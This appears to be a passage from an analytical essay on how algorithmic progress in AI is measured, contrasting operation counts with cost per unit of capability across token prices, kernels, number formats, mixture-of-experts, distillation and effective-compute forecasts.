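The restriction to open-weight models is meant to hold the mark-up steady, and the hardware step removes R. Tokens per answer, operations per token and utilisation remain. If a provider writes faster kernels and passes on the saving, the price of the answer falls and the remainder grows, though the answer takes as many operations as before. Serving the model with 4-bit numbers has the same effect, except for any gain from shorter formats that the hardware index already includes. Prices and scores alone don't show whether a saving came from changes like these or from a better algorithm. At this step, Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as "technical non-hardware progress". That description fits their number, which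 is a hardware-adjusted cost figure, but their opening definition in terms of operations does not.

They cite as support an experimental study of energy efficiency that measured a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. That gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is about 1.8-fold a year, and their own conclusion puts the study's rate near 1.7-fold. This agrees with the slowest price declines they found, which were for the least capable models, but it doesn't really support a rate of 3-fold a year.

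The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. With all open-weight models included, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year. That is less than the adjustment for cheaper hardware, so the adjusted factor is 0.85, which leaves no algorithmic progress. On AIME the adjusted factor is 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models were optimising for something else, such as speed or abilities that these tests don't cover. That is plausible, but it means the 3× rate applies only to the models that are best value on a particular test. Even among those, the rate varies with the score. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest GPQA Diamond score band and 1.7 in the lowest.

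*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the 3× and proposes distillation as the main cause. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them improve too, and reach scores that once required a much bigger model. If so, most of the remainder is a real reduction in operations, and kernels and formats contribute less than the formula would allow. The essay also argues that hardware-specific optimisations can't sustain an exponential trend, since utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number needs at least one bit. It does not measure distillation's share.

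### Token prices and the price of a finished task

Two simpler price comparisons do not hold capability constant. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-3's $60 per million input tokens in 2020 with $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model of July 2026, a 60-fold fall or about 2× a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) starts from the same $60 and ends with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 in February 2025, a 600-fold fall in less than five years. Both understate how much cheaper a GPT-3-level answer became, because the later models are far better than GPT-3. The tenfold gap between the two results comes entirely from the choice of end point.

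Prices fall much faster when capability is held constant. Stanford's AI Index 2025, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI found that, across six benchmarks, prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the performance milestone. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by 40× a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

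These are all prices per token, but buyers want finished work. If newer models use more tokens per question, a falling token price overstates the saving. The size of the saving was disputed in 2026, with two estimates that seem irreconcilable.

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. He finds that this cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. The summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compares two models that score 75% on GPQA Diamond. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, did so for about $0.30 a question, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about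 75× a year, and slows to 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye think early sellers may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up.

The other comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), which builds a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. The index tracks the posted prices of models on sale and adjusts for capability, using a scale estimated from many benchmarks. The first version of the paper reported that the price per token kept falling while the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. The revised version withdraws the claim about tasks. Its three estimates of the annual change in the log price per task are +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and all three intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had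 to apply those counts to every earlier month, so the series misses any change in how many tokens a given model uses.

The revised per-token index falls 0.51 a year in logs from January 2025 to July 2026, or about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7). This differs from Roodman's 13× partly because the two measure different things. Roodman follows whichever model, setting and token budget is cheapest for a given score, while Zhu weights every model on sale equally, including many that nobody would choose on price. In a check on 56 models from 2025, weighting by usage steepened the decline from 1.94 to 3.07 in logs, or from about 7× to 22× a year. Zhu also notes that the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13×.

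"The same capability" is hard to measure here, as it is for operation counts. Zhu's audit flagged six of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, possibly because later models had seen the questions in training. Dropping them left the ranking of models almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but slowed the estimated decline to between 0.34 and 0.38 a year. The index depends on how far apart models are, which a ranking doesn't measure.

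| Source | Price | Held constant | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From BERT to Frontier Agents* | per token, GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 Luna | nothing | 2× |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | per token, GPT-3 to Gemini 2.0 Flash | nothing | about 4× |
| PYMNTS | per token | GPT-3.5's level | about 19× |
| Epoch AI | per token | benchmark score | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman | per question, cheapest route | benchmark score | 13× |
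| Gundlach and colleagues | per benchmark run, best-value models | benchmark score | 5× to 12× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, open-weight only | benchmark score and hardware prices | about 3× |
| Zhu | per token, all models on sale | capability scale | 1.7× |

The evidence favours a steep fall in the price of answering a fixed set of test questions. Roodman finds prices dropping several-fold a year even after counting the tokens a model actually uses, as do Gundlach and colleagues. This may not hold for work without a fixed answer, because benchmark prices leave out the cost of failed attempts and of having a person check the result.

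Buyers' bills may rise even as the cost of a given capability falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks grew between 3× and 18× a year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the growth in cost per task to models taking on longer tasks. It estimates that on the longest tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a human would.

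### The price of running a model and the cost of training one

A developer pays for a training run once but pays to run the model every time a customer uses it. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. Developers can reduce one expense by increasing the other. For example, a developer might reach the same score with half the parameters by training on eight times as many tokens. Training then takes four times as many operations, but running the model takes half as many per token, so efficiency falls by a factor of four in training and doubles in use.

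Distillation widens the gap, because someone has to pay for a large model before the cheap small one can exist. Training costs for frontier language models have risen about 3.5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, while the price of any given capability has fallen sharply.

For image classifiers, the efficiency of training and of running models improved together. OpenAI reported in 2020 that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per image after five years. That is a halving every 15 months, close to the 16 months it found for training. OpenAI suggested that the two might improve at similar rates, and it valued cheaper running mainly for its economic effects, not for speeding up research. There is less reason to expect such a match for language models. A 3× yearly fall in the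 cost of running them is close to the 2.8× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for training, but the two figures measure different quantities and their similarity is a coincidence. Dario Amodei's "compute multiplier", which he put at about 4× a year, also includes more efficient use of hardware.

### What a buyer learns from cost

Measuring progress by cost shows what a buyer can get for a given budget. It makes no difference to a hospital or a small laboratory whether the saving came from a better-designed model or a better kernel. Cost also reflects everything that makes a run cheaper, including improvements that do not change the operation count, and outsiders can often observe it even when developers keep their parameter and token counts secret.

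Measuring the cost of a given capability can also show when apparent progress comes from spending more. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale. With the price of running the test held constant, they rose by 0.68 a year, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. On AIME, the corresponding figures were 2.6 and 2.2.

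A fall in price can have several causes, and attempts to separate them are fragile. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of competition by dividing the price decline for closed models by the decline for open ones. From their tables, that ratio is about 1.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME, over the same period and in the same market. Competition may also affect open-weight prices, because a provider can sell below cost to win customers. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, made a similar objection to the 13× figure. AI companies have been running at a loss with investors' money, so some of the fall in price may be subsidy. He expected that adding the operating losses back would make the curve much flatter.

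## How each measure classifies kernels, number formats and other changes

The run of 10²⁴ operations from the first section (H100s, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation, $2 per chip-hour) shows how differently the two senses treat equal savings. Suppose the developer reaches the same loss after each of these changes, made one at a time:

- A better model design halves the number of operations needed.
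- Better kernels raise utilisation from 40% to 60%.
- A switch to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak rate, and utilisation stays at 40%.

| Change | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Gain in the operations sense | Gain in the cost sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 702,000 | $1.40 million | | |
| Half the operations | 5 × 10²³ | 351,000 | $0.70 million | 2 | 2 |
| 60% utilisation | 10²⁴ | 468,000 | $0.94 million | 1 | 1.5 |
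| 8-bit arithmetic | 10²⁴ | 351,000 | $0.70 million | 1 | 2 |
| All of them together | 5 × 10²³ | 117,000 | $0.23 million | 2 | 6 |

The better design and the 8-bit arithmetic cut the cost by the same amount, so the cost alone does not show which one was used. Only the better design counts as progress in loss per operation.

These examples are easy to classify because each changes a single term of the cost identity. Real changes often affect several terms, sometimes in opposite directions. They also show that "the number of operations" can mean two things. The formula count is 6 × parameters × tokens, or a similar figure calculated from the model's design. The executed count is the number of additions and multiplications the chips perform. The two are close enough for most purposes, but they differ noticeably in several of the cases below.

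### FlashAttention

In attention, the model scores each token in a passage against the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one (a step called softmax), and uses the weights to combine information from the tokens. A passage of N tokens gives an N × N grid of scores. Standard software writes this grid to the chip's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes out the weights and reads those back. The softmax needs little arithmetic per number, so the chip spends most of its time during these steps waiting for memory.

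Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, removed most of the memory traffic by working in blocks small enough for the fast on-chip memory. Softmax divides each entry by a total over its whole row, but no single block contains a whole row. Their kernel therefore keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row, and rescales the partial result whenever a new block comes in. The result is the same as with the standard method, without any approximation. For the backward pass, the kernel recalculates the attention weights on the chip instead of storing them in main memory. This adds arithmetic but takes less time than fetching the stored weights.

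They measured the forward and backward passes of attention for GPT-2 medium on an A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention performs 13% more operations in less than a fifth of the time, so the chip performs operations about 6.5 times as fast. The gain over a whole training run is smaller because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues report a threefold speed-up for GPT-2, and a 15% speed-up for BERT-large, an older language model, over a run that already held a speed record. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that the usual speed-up over standard software is two- to threefold and that the number of operations still grows with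 the square of the passage length.

So FlashAttention is a large gain in the cost sense, no gain by the formula count, and a slight loss by the executed count. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) ranks innovations by "compute-equivalent gain", a ratio of compute in which compute is proportional to active parameters times training steps. It therefore gives FlashAttention a gain of 1 and reports the speed-up separately. The paper's experiments on two small GPT-2-style models support that choice. FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes and from 484 to 320 minutes, while the number of steps needed to reach the baseline's loss hardly changed (gains of 1.06 and 1.00).

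The distinction is easy to lose in a summary. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a newsletter article by one of the co-authors about the same experiments, lists FlashAttention among three innovations with a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5, and leaves out the caveat. The other two are layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode the position of each token. Measured separately on the smaller model, they gave gains of 1.84 and 1.87, which multiply to 3.43. FlashAttention therefore contributes next to nothing to the 3.5, even though it was the one that made the runs faster.

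### Recomputing results to save memory

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding results and recalculating them later, which adds operations that the formula leaves out. Recalculating the whole forward pass raises the executed count from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, an increase of a third.

In the example run, full recomputation at the same delivered rate would take about 936,000 chip-hours instead of 702,000. An analyst using the formula count would record this as a fall in utilisation from 40% to 30%. Dao and colleagues note that the extra operations usually slow a run, but FlashAttention's recomputation saves time.

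Recomputing may still save a developer money. Suppose the model does not otherwise fit in memory, and the alternative is to spread it over many more chips, where time spent exchanging data cuts utilisation to 25%. That run would take about 1.12 million chip-hours, so recomputation is cheaper despite the extra arithmetic. Its effect on cost depends on what the developer would have done without it, which the operation count does not show.

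### Mixture-of-experts and other changes of design

A mixture-of-experts model saves operations by sending each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 16-billion-parameter model of this kind from DeepSeek that performed about as well as Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute.

The experts are on different chips, so the data for each token has to travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, has 58 mixture-of-experts layers with two such exchanges each. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), before engineers optimise these exchanges, they typically take about 20% of training time when NVIDIA's fastest links join the chips holding the experts, and 40% to 60% when the data has to cross between servers. The experts are also small and finish their arithmetic quickly,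 which leaves little computing time to overlap with the communication.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter model at 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. After the developers reorganised the communication and made other changes, utilisation reached 30.0% on about 6,000 chips. Throughput rose 2.4-fold, with the additional chips contributing a factor of 1.5 and the higher utilisation a factor of 1.6.

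If the 40% figure held for the example run, the run would need 4 × 10²³ operations. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different models and chips.

| Utilisation of the mixture-of-experts run | Chip-hours | Gain in the operations sense | Gain in the cost sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the dense run | 281,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30.0% | 374,000 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 18.9% | 594,000 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

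At the lowest utilisation, nearly all of the saving in operations is wasted. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) treats communication as the critical bottleneck, but it reports that in practice recent mixture-of-experts models still cost about a tenth as much to train as dense models of the same quality. So the design counts as progress in both senses, but the work that makes it run well counts only in the cost sense.

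Estimates for mixture-of-experts also show how chip time can enter a measure defined in operations. Sanderson and colleagues get their upper estimate of its compute-equivalent gain, about 11, by dividing the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B by the 2.788 million that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. That is a ratio of chip times on two different GPUs, and DeepSeek also trained in mixed precision, which saves chip time without reducing the operation count. They acknowledge confounding factors and consider a gain of about 7, from a comparison with matched operations, more reliable.

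Some new architectures do not reduce operations, although people tend to think of architecture as the clearest kind of algorithmic progress. In standard attention, each of several parallel "heads" stores its own data about earlier tokens, whereas in multi-query attention the heads share one copy. Sanderson and colleagues cite the original measurements, in which this change reduced training time only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token. Writing text became 12 times faster, going from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token, because the model had far less stored data to reread for each new token. Measured in training operations, the gain is a factor of about 1, but the change lowers the cost of running the model.

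### Optimisers that do more work per step

An optimiser can add operations to each training step and still reduce the total if the model needs fewer steps. Muon, a recent example, puts each update through a series of matrix multiplications that ordinary optimisers don't perform. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss on eight H100s in the shortest time. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that developers have since used Muon for large models such as Kimi K2.

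The formula 6 × N × D includes the saving in tokens D but not the optimiser's own arithmetic. How much that matters depends on the number of tokens per step. Suppose an optimiser performs ten extra multiplications of n × n matrices for every n × n matrix of parameters. Each takes about 2n³ operations, so the addition is 20n³. Processing B tokens with those parameters takes 6n²B operations. The overhead is therefore

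20n³ ÷ 6n²B ≈ 3.3 × n ÷ B

With n = 4,096 and a million tokens per step, the new optimiser's own operations add about 1.4% to the formula count, so the formula is close enough. With 50,000 tokens per step they add 27%, and an optimiser that saved a quarter of the tokens would save hardly any operations. Both measures classify the optimiser correctly if the count includes every operation the chip performs. The formula count leaves out the optimiser's own operations, so it overstates the gain, most of all in small experiments.

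### Fast matrix multiplication

The formula has the opposite bias with faster ways of multiplying matrices. The standard method multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix with 2MNK operations. This takes eight block multiplications if we split each matrix into four blocks. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to get the same answer, in exact arithmetic, with seven, though it needs more additions. One round removes an eighth of the multiplication work, and applying the method again inside each block removes more.

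The additions make Strassen's method hard to use. The chip must form sums of blocks before multiplying and combine the products afterwards, which takes a lot of memory traffic for little arithmetic. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) calculates that the method needs fewer operations once matrices reach just 16 × 16. Published versions for ordinary processors and GPUs started to save time only at larger sizes, which ranged from roughly 900 to 20,000 depending on the version.

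*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) narrowed that gap. The software does the block sums on the chip where it can, and switches to the standard method when it predicts that memory traffic would cancel the gain. Across matrix shapes taken from three current models, it beat the best standard libraries by about 7.5% on NVIDIA's H20 GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, 11.8% on the A100 in 32-bit, and up to 17.9% on general-purpose processors. To keep the comparison fair, the paper calculates every speed as 2MNK, the standard method's operation count, divided by running time, whichever method the chip used. As a result, some of the reported speeds exceed the chip's peak rate.

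If a developer trained with software that uses fast multiplication, the formula count would stay the same because it is made from the model's design. Most of the counts behind published estimates of algorithmic progress are made this way, so they would show no gain. The reduction in operations would look like higher utilisation, possibly above 100%, since the 100% limit holds only for executed operations. The count of executed operations would fall, so by that count fast multiplication is progress in the operations sense. It is also the kind of progress that the word "algorithm" originally described. Hernandez and Brown introduce their measure by analogy with sorting, where computer scientists judge a method by how many operations it needs.

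### 8-bit training as a border case

8-bit training counts as algorithmic progress only in the cost sense, as long as the model reaches the same loss after the same number of tokens. Experiments differ on whether it does.

Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025), in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens at NVIDIA, using a format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor. Its perplexity, an error measure equal to e raised to the power of the loss, stayed within 0.5% of the 16-bit run throughout. This result depended on their choice of number format and rounding rule. A variant with a wider range and less precision for the gradients (the numbers that tell the optimiser how to adjust the parameters) worked well in a model with 843 million parameters but did substantial damage at 8 billion. The rounding rule in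 the published standard also caused problems, so they replaced it.

The Apertus project, which trained an open multilingual model, tried 8-bit arithmetic partway through a run. *Apertus* (2025) reports that throughput rose 26.3%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU, and the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens, the loss rose more seriously, and the team went back to 16-bit arithmetic.

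Even a small rise in loss affects the classification. Under the power law L = E + a × C^(−α), a developer can offset a small loss increase ΔL by increasing operations by a fraction of about ΔL ÷ (α × (L − E)). With α = 0.1 and L − E = 1 for illustration, a rise of 0.01 takes about 10% more operations to offset. If the loss had stayed 0.01 higher, a 26.3% speed-up would have been a cost gain of about 1.15 but an operations gain of about 0.91, which is a step backwards. On the same values, a 0.5% difference in perplexity corresponds to about 5% of the operations. "Matches 16-bit training" therefore means that any difference is equivalent to at most a few per cent of the compute, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes but not exactly zero.

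Cost also falls by less than the doubled peak rate implies. *MOSS* (2025) found nearly identical loss curves for 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the 8-bit version trained 34% faster. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) found that 8-bit training took 7% to 22% less time and reached equal accuracy. At a 34% speed-up, the example run would take about 524,000 chip-hours rather than the 351,000 in the first table.

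Sometimes a number format and a model's design change together. After their failed attempt, members of the Apertus team reordered the normalisation layers and got stable 8-bit training. The new order is a change of architecture, so someone sorting innovations by type would group it with the transformer. If it needs as many operations as the old order, its only benefit is to make cheaper arithmetic usable, and it counts as progress only when measured by cost per unit of capability.

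### Better data and distillation

Filtering the training text changes neither the kernels nor the architecture, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts it in a separate category. It reduces operations if the model needs fewer tokens to reach the same performance. In the 2026 essay *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach compares GPT-2 with Karpathy's 2024 replication, which used text filtered for educational value. GPT-2 processed about 100 billion tokens, and the replication matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, with fewer than 30 billion. Gundlach warns that better text explains only part of this reduction. OpenAI had repeated the same text many times and probably divided its compute badly between parameters and tokens, and the filtered text may suit HellaSwag in particular.

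Whether the saving remains depends on which work we count as part of the run. In distillation, for example, suppose a small model with 8 billion parameters learns from 1 trillion tokens written by a model with 400 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations. Writing the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³, about 17 times as many. The method is very efficient if we count only the small model's training and wasteful if we include the writing. If the developer trains twenty small models on the same text, the result changes again because the writing can be divided among them. The cost measure has the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether the small model's cost includes the cost of the text.

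### The rule each sense implies

In the operations sense, a change counts if it would shorten the training run on an imaginary chip that performs every addition and multiplication at the same speed and moves data instantly. A design that learns from fewer tokens would count, but faster kernels and shorter number formats would not. In the fixed-hardware version of the cost sense, a change counts if the new method costs less than the old one to run on the same real chips at the same rental price.

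| Change | Formula count | Executed count | Chip time on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better kernels or compiler | same | same | falls |
| FlashAttention | same | rises slightly | falls |
| Full recomputation | same | rises by a third | rises, unless memory is the limit |
| Mixture-of-experts | falls | falls | falls by less if communication is slow |
| Costlier optimiser, fewer steps | falls | falls if the saving exceeds the added work | usually follows the executed count |
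| Fast matrix multiplication | same | falls | falls for large matrices only |
| 8-bit training, loss unchanged | same | same | falls |
| Multi-query attention | about the same | about the same | same in training, falls in use |
| Filtered data | falls | falls, before adding the filter's own work | falls |
| Distillation | falls for the small model | may rise if the count includes writing the text | same dependence |

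Neither rule settles some cases, such as a change that saves time only on a new chip. Mishra and colleagues had to simulate their 8-bit format because the Hopper GPUs they trained on (the H100's generation) lack circuits for it, so it saved no time. The next generation, Blackwell, has those circuits and does the matrix arithmetic at twice the 16-bit rate. The fixed-hardware version gives either no gain or a gain of up to 2x, depending on which chip we hold fixed, and the rule doesn't specify which one to choose. The operations sense avoids this problem only because it credits neither the chip designers nor the people who worked out how to train in the new format.

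Releases that bundle several changes are also hard to classify. METR's list of speedrun records includes a new optimiser, a PyTorch upgrade and a fused kernel, all judged by elapsed time. Many entries combine several changes, and Gundlach, who asked the AI model Claude to sort each record into a single category, calls the sorting inherently subjective. Dividing such a gain between the two senses requires counting the operations before and after, or rerunning the training with one change removed.

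Both rules also work only if the old method could reach the same result. Gundlach argues that much of the work on kernels and parallel training makes larger models possible and does less to make existing ones cheaper. FlashAttention similarly made longer inputs possible. Dao and colleagues used it to train the first transformer to score better than chance on Path-X, a yes-or-no test with sequences of 16,000 tokens, and it got 61.4% right. No earlier transformer had beaten chance at any number of operations or any price, so neither rule has an earlier figure to compare with the new one.

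## Effective compute, and how forecasts mix the two measures

Forecasters often want a single number that covers both larger training runs and better methods. The usual choice is effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as follows:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The factor compares a model's methods with those of a reference year. Suppose a run uses 10²⁵ operations, and its methods need a fifth of the operations that 2023 methods would need for the same result. Its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 terms, because a developer using 2023 methods would need that many to get the same result.

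In an early estimate of this kind, Hernandez and Brown calculated in 2020 that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain, which they had measured on image classifiers, by a 300,000-fold rise in the number of operations. They considered the 25-fold figure conservative, because a wholly new capability might represent a gain of 100-fold or more.

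Multiplying the two terms gives the right answer only if every improvement appears in exactly one of them. Forecasters who measure one term by operations and the other by cost can leave an improvement out or count it twice.

### Matching the efficiency factor to the compute figure

The cost identity shows where each improvement belongs. Solving it for the number of operations gives spending × price-performance × utilisation, so

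effective compute = spending × price-performance × utilisation × operations-sense factor

The cost-sense factor on fixed hardware already contains utilisation. It therefore has to go with a figure that leaves utilisation out, such as chip-hours.

Suppose a developer spends $1.4 million on H100s and gets 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation. A year later, the developer spends the same amount on the same chips at the same price. Better kernels have raised utilisation to 60%, which gives 1.5 times as many operations, and a better method needs half the operations to reach any given loss. The same spending therefore buys three times as much effective compute, and matching the new model with last year's kernels and methods would cost $4.2 million.

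| Compute figure | Its growth | Efficiency factor | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations delivered | 1.5 | 2 (operations sense) | 3 |
| Chip-hours on H100s | 1 | 3 (cost sense, fixed hardware) | 3 |
| Dollars × peak operations per dollar | 1 | 2 (operations sense) | 2 |
| Operations delivered | 1.5 | 3 (cost sense, fixed hardware) | 4.5 |

An analyst who starts from dollars and the chip's peak rate misses the gain from better kernels, because neither includes utilisation. An analyst who starts from delivered operations and then applies the factor for falling cost per unit of capability counts that gain twice, because better kernels both increased the number of operations delivered and lowered the cost.

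Number formats further complicate the calculation when the analyst starts from dollars. Suppose the developer also moves to 8-bit arithmetic, keeps 60% utilisation and loses no accuracy, so that the true gain is 6. If the analyst uses the dense 16-bit peak for both years, the calculation still gives 2. Using the dense 16-bit peak for the first year and the dense 8-bit peak for the second gives 4, which omits only the gain from the kernels. If the analyst mistakenly uses the data sheet's 8-bit figure "with sparsity" for the second year, the result is 8, which is too high.

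In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes's main complaint about estimates from inside AI companies is that they double count. We can add chip numbers to his example of the growing cluster. Suppose the developer goes from 10,000 chips to 30,000. At 60% utilisation, the original cluster did the work of 6,000 fully used chips. The larger one does the work of 12,000 at 40% utilisation, and of 18,000 once the engineers restore utilisation to 60%.

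Delivered compute has therefore tripled. We could describe this as a doubling from the new chips and a factor of 1.5 from programming, or as three times as many chips at an unchanged utilisation. But if the company reports a 1.5× algorithmic gain and an outside analyst multiplies it by the threefold growth in chips, the analyst gets 4.5×. After four such expansions, the analyst would report 410-fold growth instead of the true 81-fold.

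Byrnes would put the programming under "more compute", since utilisation ends up where it started. In a similar example about number formats, a developer buys chips with fast low-precision circuits, and its engineers make training work in the new format, cutting the price by a factor of 1.3. A price-performance index that follows the new format already includes this gain, so counting the engineers' work as well would turn 1.3 into about 1.7. One reader of the essay pointed out that hardware and software gains are hard to separate even in principle, because new chips need new software before anyone can use their new features.

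### Forecasts that count operations

Several well-known forecasts combine a count of operations with a factor for algorithmic progress per operation. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measure training compute in FLOP, multiply it by an algorithmic multiplier, and relate the product to the length of task that AI models can complete. They assume that the multiplier's growth depends on how much compute goes into experiments, so a slowdown in compute would slow the growth of both training compute and the multiplier.

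*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses growth rates of 4.5× a year for physical training compute and 3× a year for the efficiency of training algorithms. At those relative rates, a 10,000-fold increase in physical compute would come with an 835-fold gain in efficiency. The paper rounds this up to 1,000 and arrives at a ten-million-fold increase in effective compute over a decade. It also includes post-training enhancements worth another 3× a year, and puts the current growth of effective compute at 30× a year. The unrounded product of the three rates is about 40×, a third higher. The post-training rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's Anson Ho knew of one main estimate, also 3× a year, which Anthropic had published as an informal figure without giving its reasoning.

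Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines effective compute as software × physical compute. It treats takeoff as the period between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable system. He treats software, hardware and spending as separate terms, and by software he means the quality of the algorithms for training AI. Better kernels increase physical compute if that means the operations actually delivered. If it means the chips' peak capacity, the gains from better kernels have to be counted as software or they are left out.

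The choice makes little difference to the answer to Davidson's question. If operations grow 4.5× a year and efficiency 3×, both at constant rates, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about 3.5 years. Adding a 10% yearly rise in utilisation shortens this by about six weeks. In Davidson's own model the rates speed up as AI takes over more of the research, so these times only illustrate the size of the error. Uncertainty about the efficiency rate has a much larger effect. With Ho's best guess of 10× a year instead of 3×, the crossing takes 2.4 years.

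Ho's 10× figure measures progress per operation, but his evidence that progress is fast includes Amodei's 4×, which measures progress by cost. He could fairly reply that mixing the two does no harm, because any gain from kernels would be small compared with his interval of 2× to 50×.

He points out that distillation is a more serious problem for his definition. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT model and took about 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. The efficiency factor is therefore more than 30. But spending BERT's full training budget on distillation from BERT would not produce a model equivalent to 30 BERTs, because the small model learns from one that already exists. The factor measures how much less compute a developer needs to reproduce BERT, so we should not multiply a run's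 compute by it when the run is meant to surpass every existing model.

The same caution applies to MIRI's catch-up rate of up to 60× a year, although it is based on operation counts and so doesn't mix the two senses. Epoch AI's list of estimates gives MIRI's median as 16× and its all-things-considered guess as 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. To the extent that the catching up relied on distillation, multiplying any of these rates by the growth of the largest training runs would overstate how fast the most capable models improve.

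### Amodei's compute multiplier

Forecasters also use a figure from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, describes progress as a shift in the curve that relates capability to money. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. An innovation with a compute multiplier of 2 cuts these costs to $5 million and $50 million. The innovation can be a change in the model's architecture or "a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware", and new generations of hardware have the same effect. According to Amodei, AI companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of 2, and very occasionally of 10.

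This is the cost sense. Amodei then cites his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, which is Hernandez and Brown's operations-sense rate for image classifiers. He says that progress has probably sped up since and that the old figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", and he guesses that the current rate is about 4× a year. The increase from 1.68× to 4× therefore reflects both faster progress and a broader definition, and he does not say how much each contributes.

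Amodei uses the 4× mainly to judge whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had made an exceptional breakthrough with DeepSeek-V3. He reasons that a year of normal progress should make a model 3 to 4 times cheaper to train, and he judges DeepSeek-V3 to be about 2× behind the leading American models on the scaling curve. A training cost about 8 times lower than theirs would then be on trend. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, and Amodei puts the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, DeepSeek-V3 was 5 times cheaper, which puts it behind the trend.

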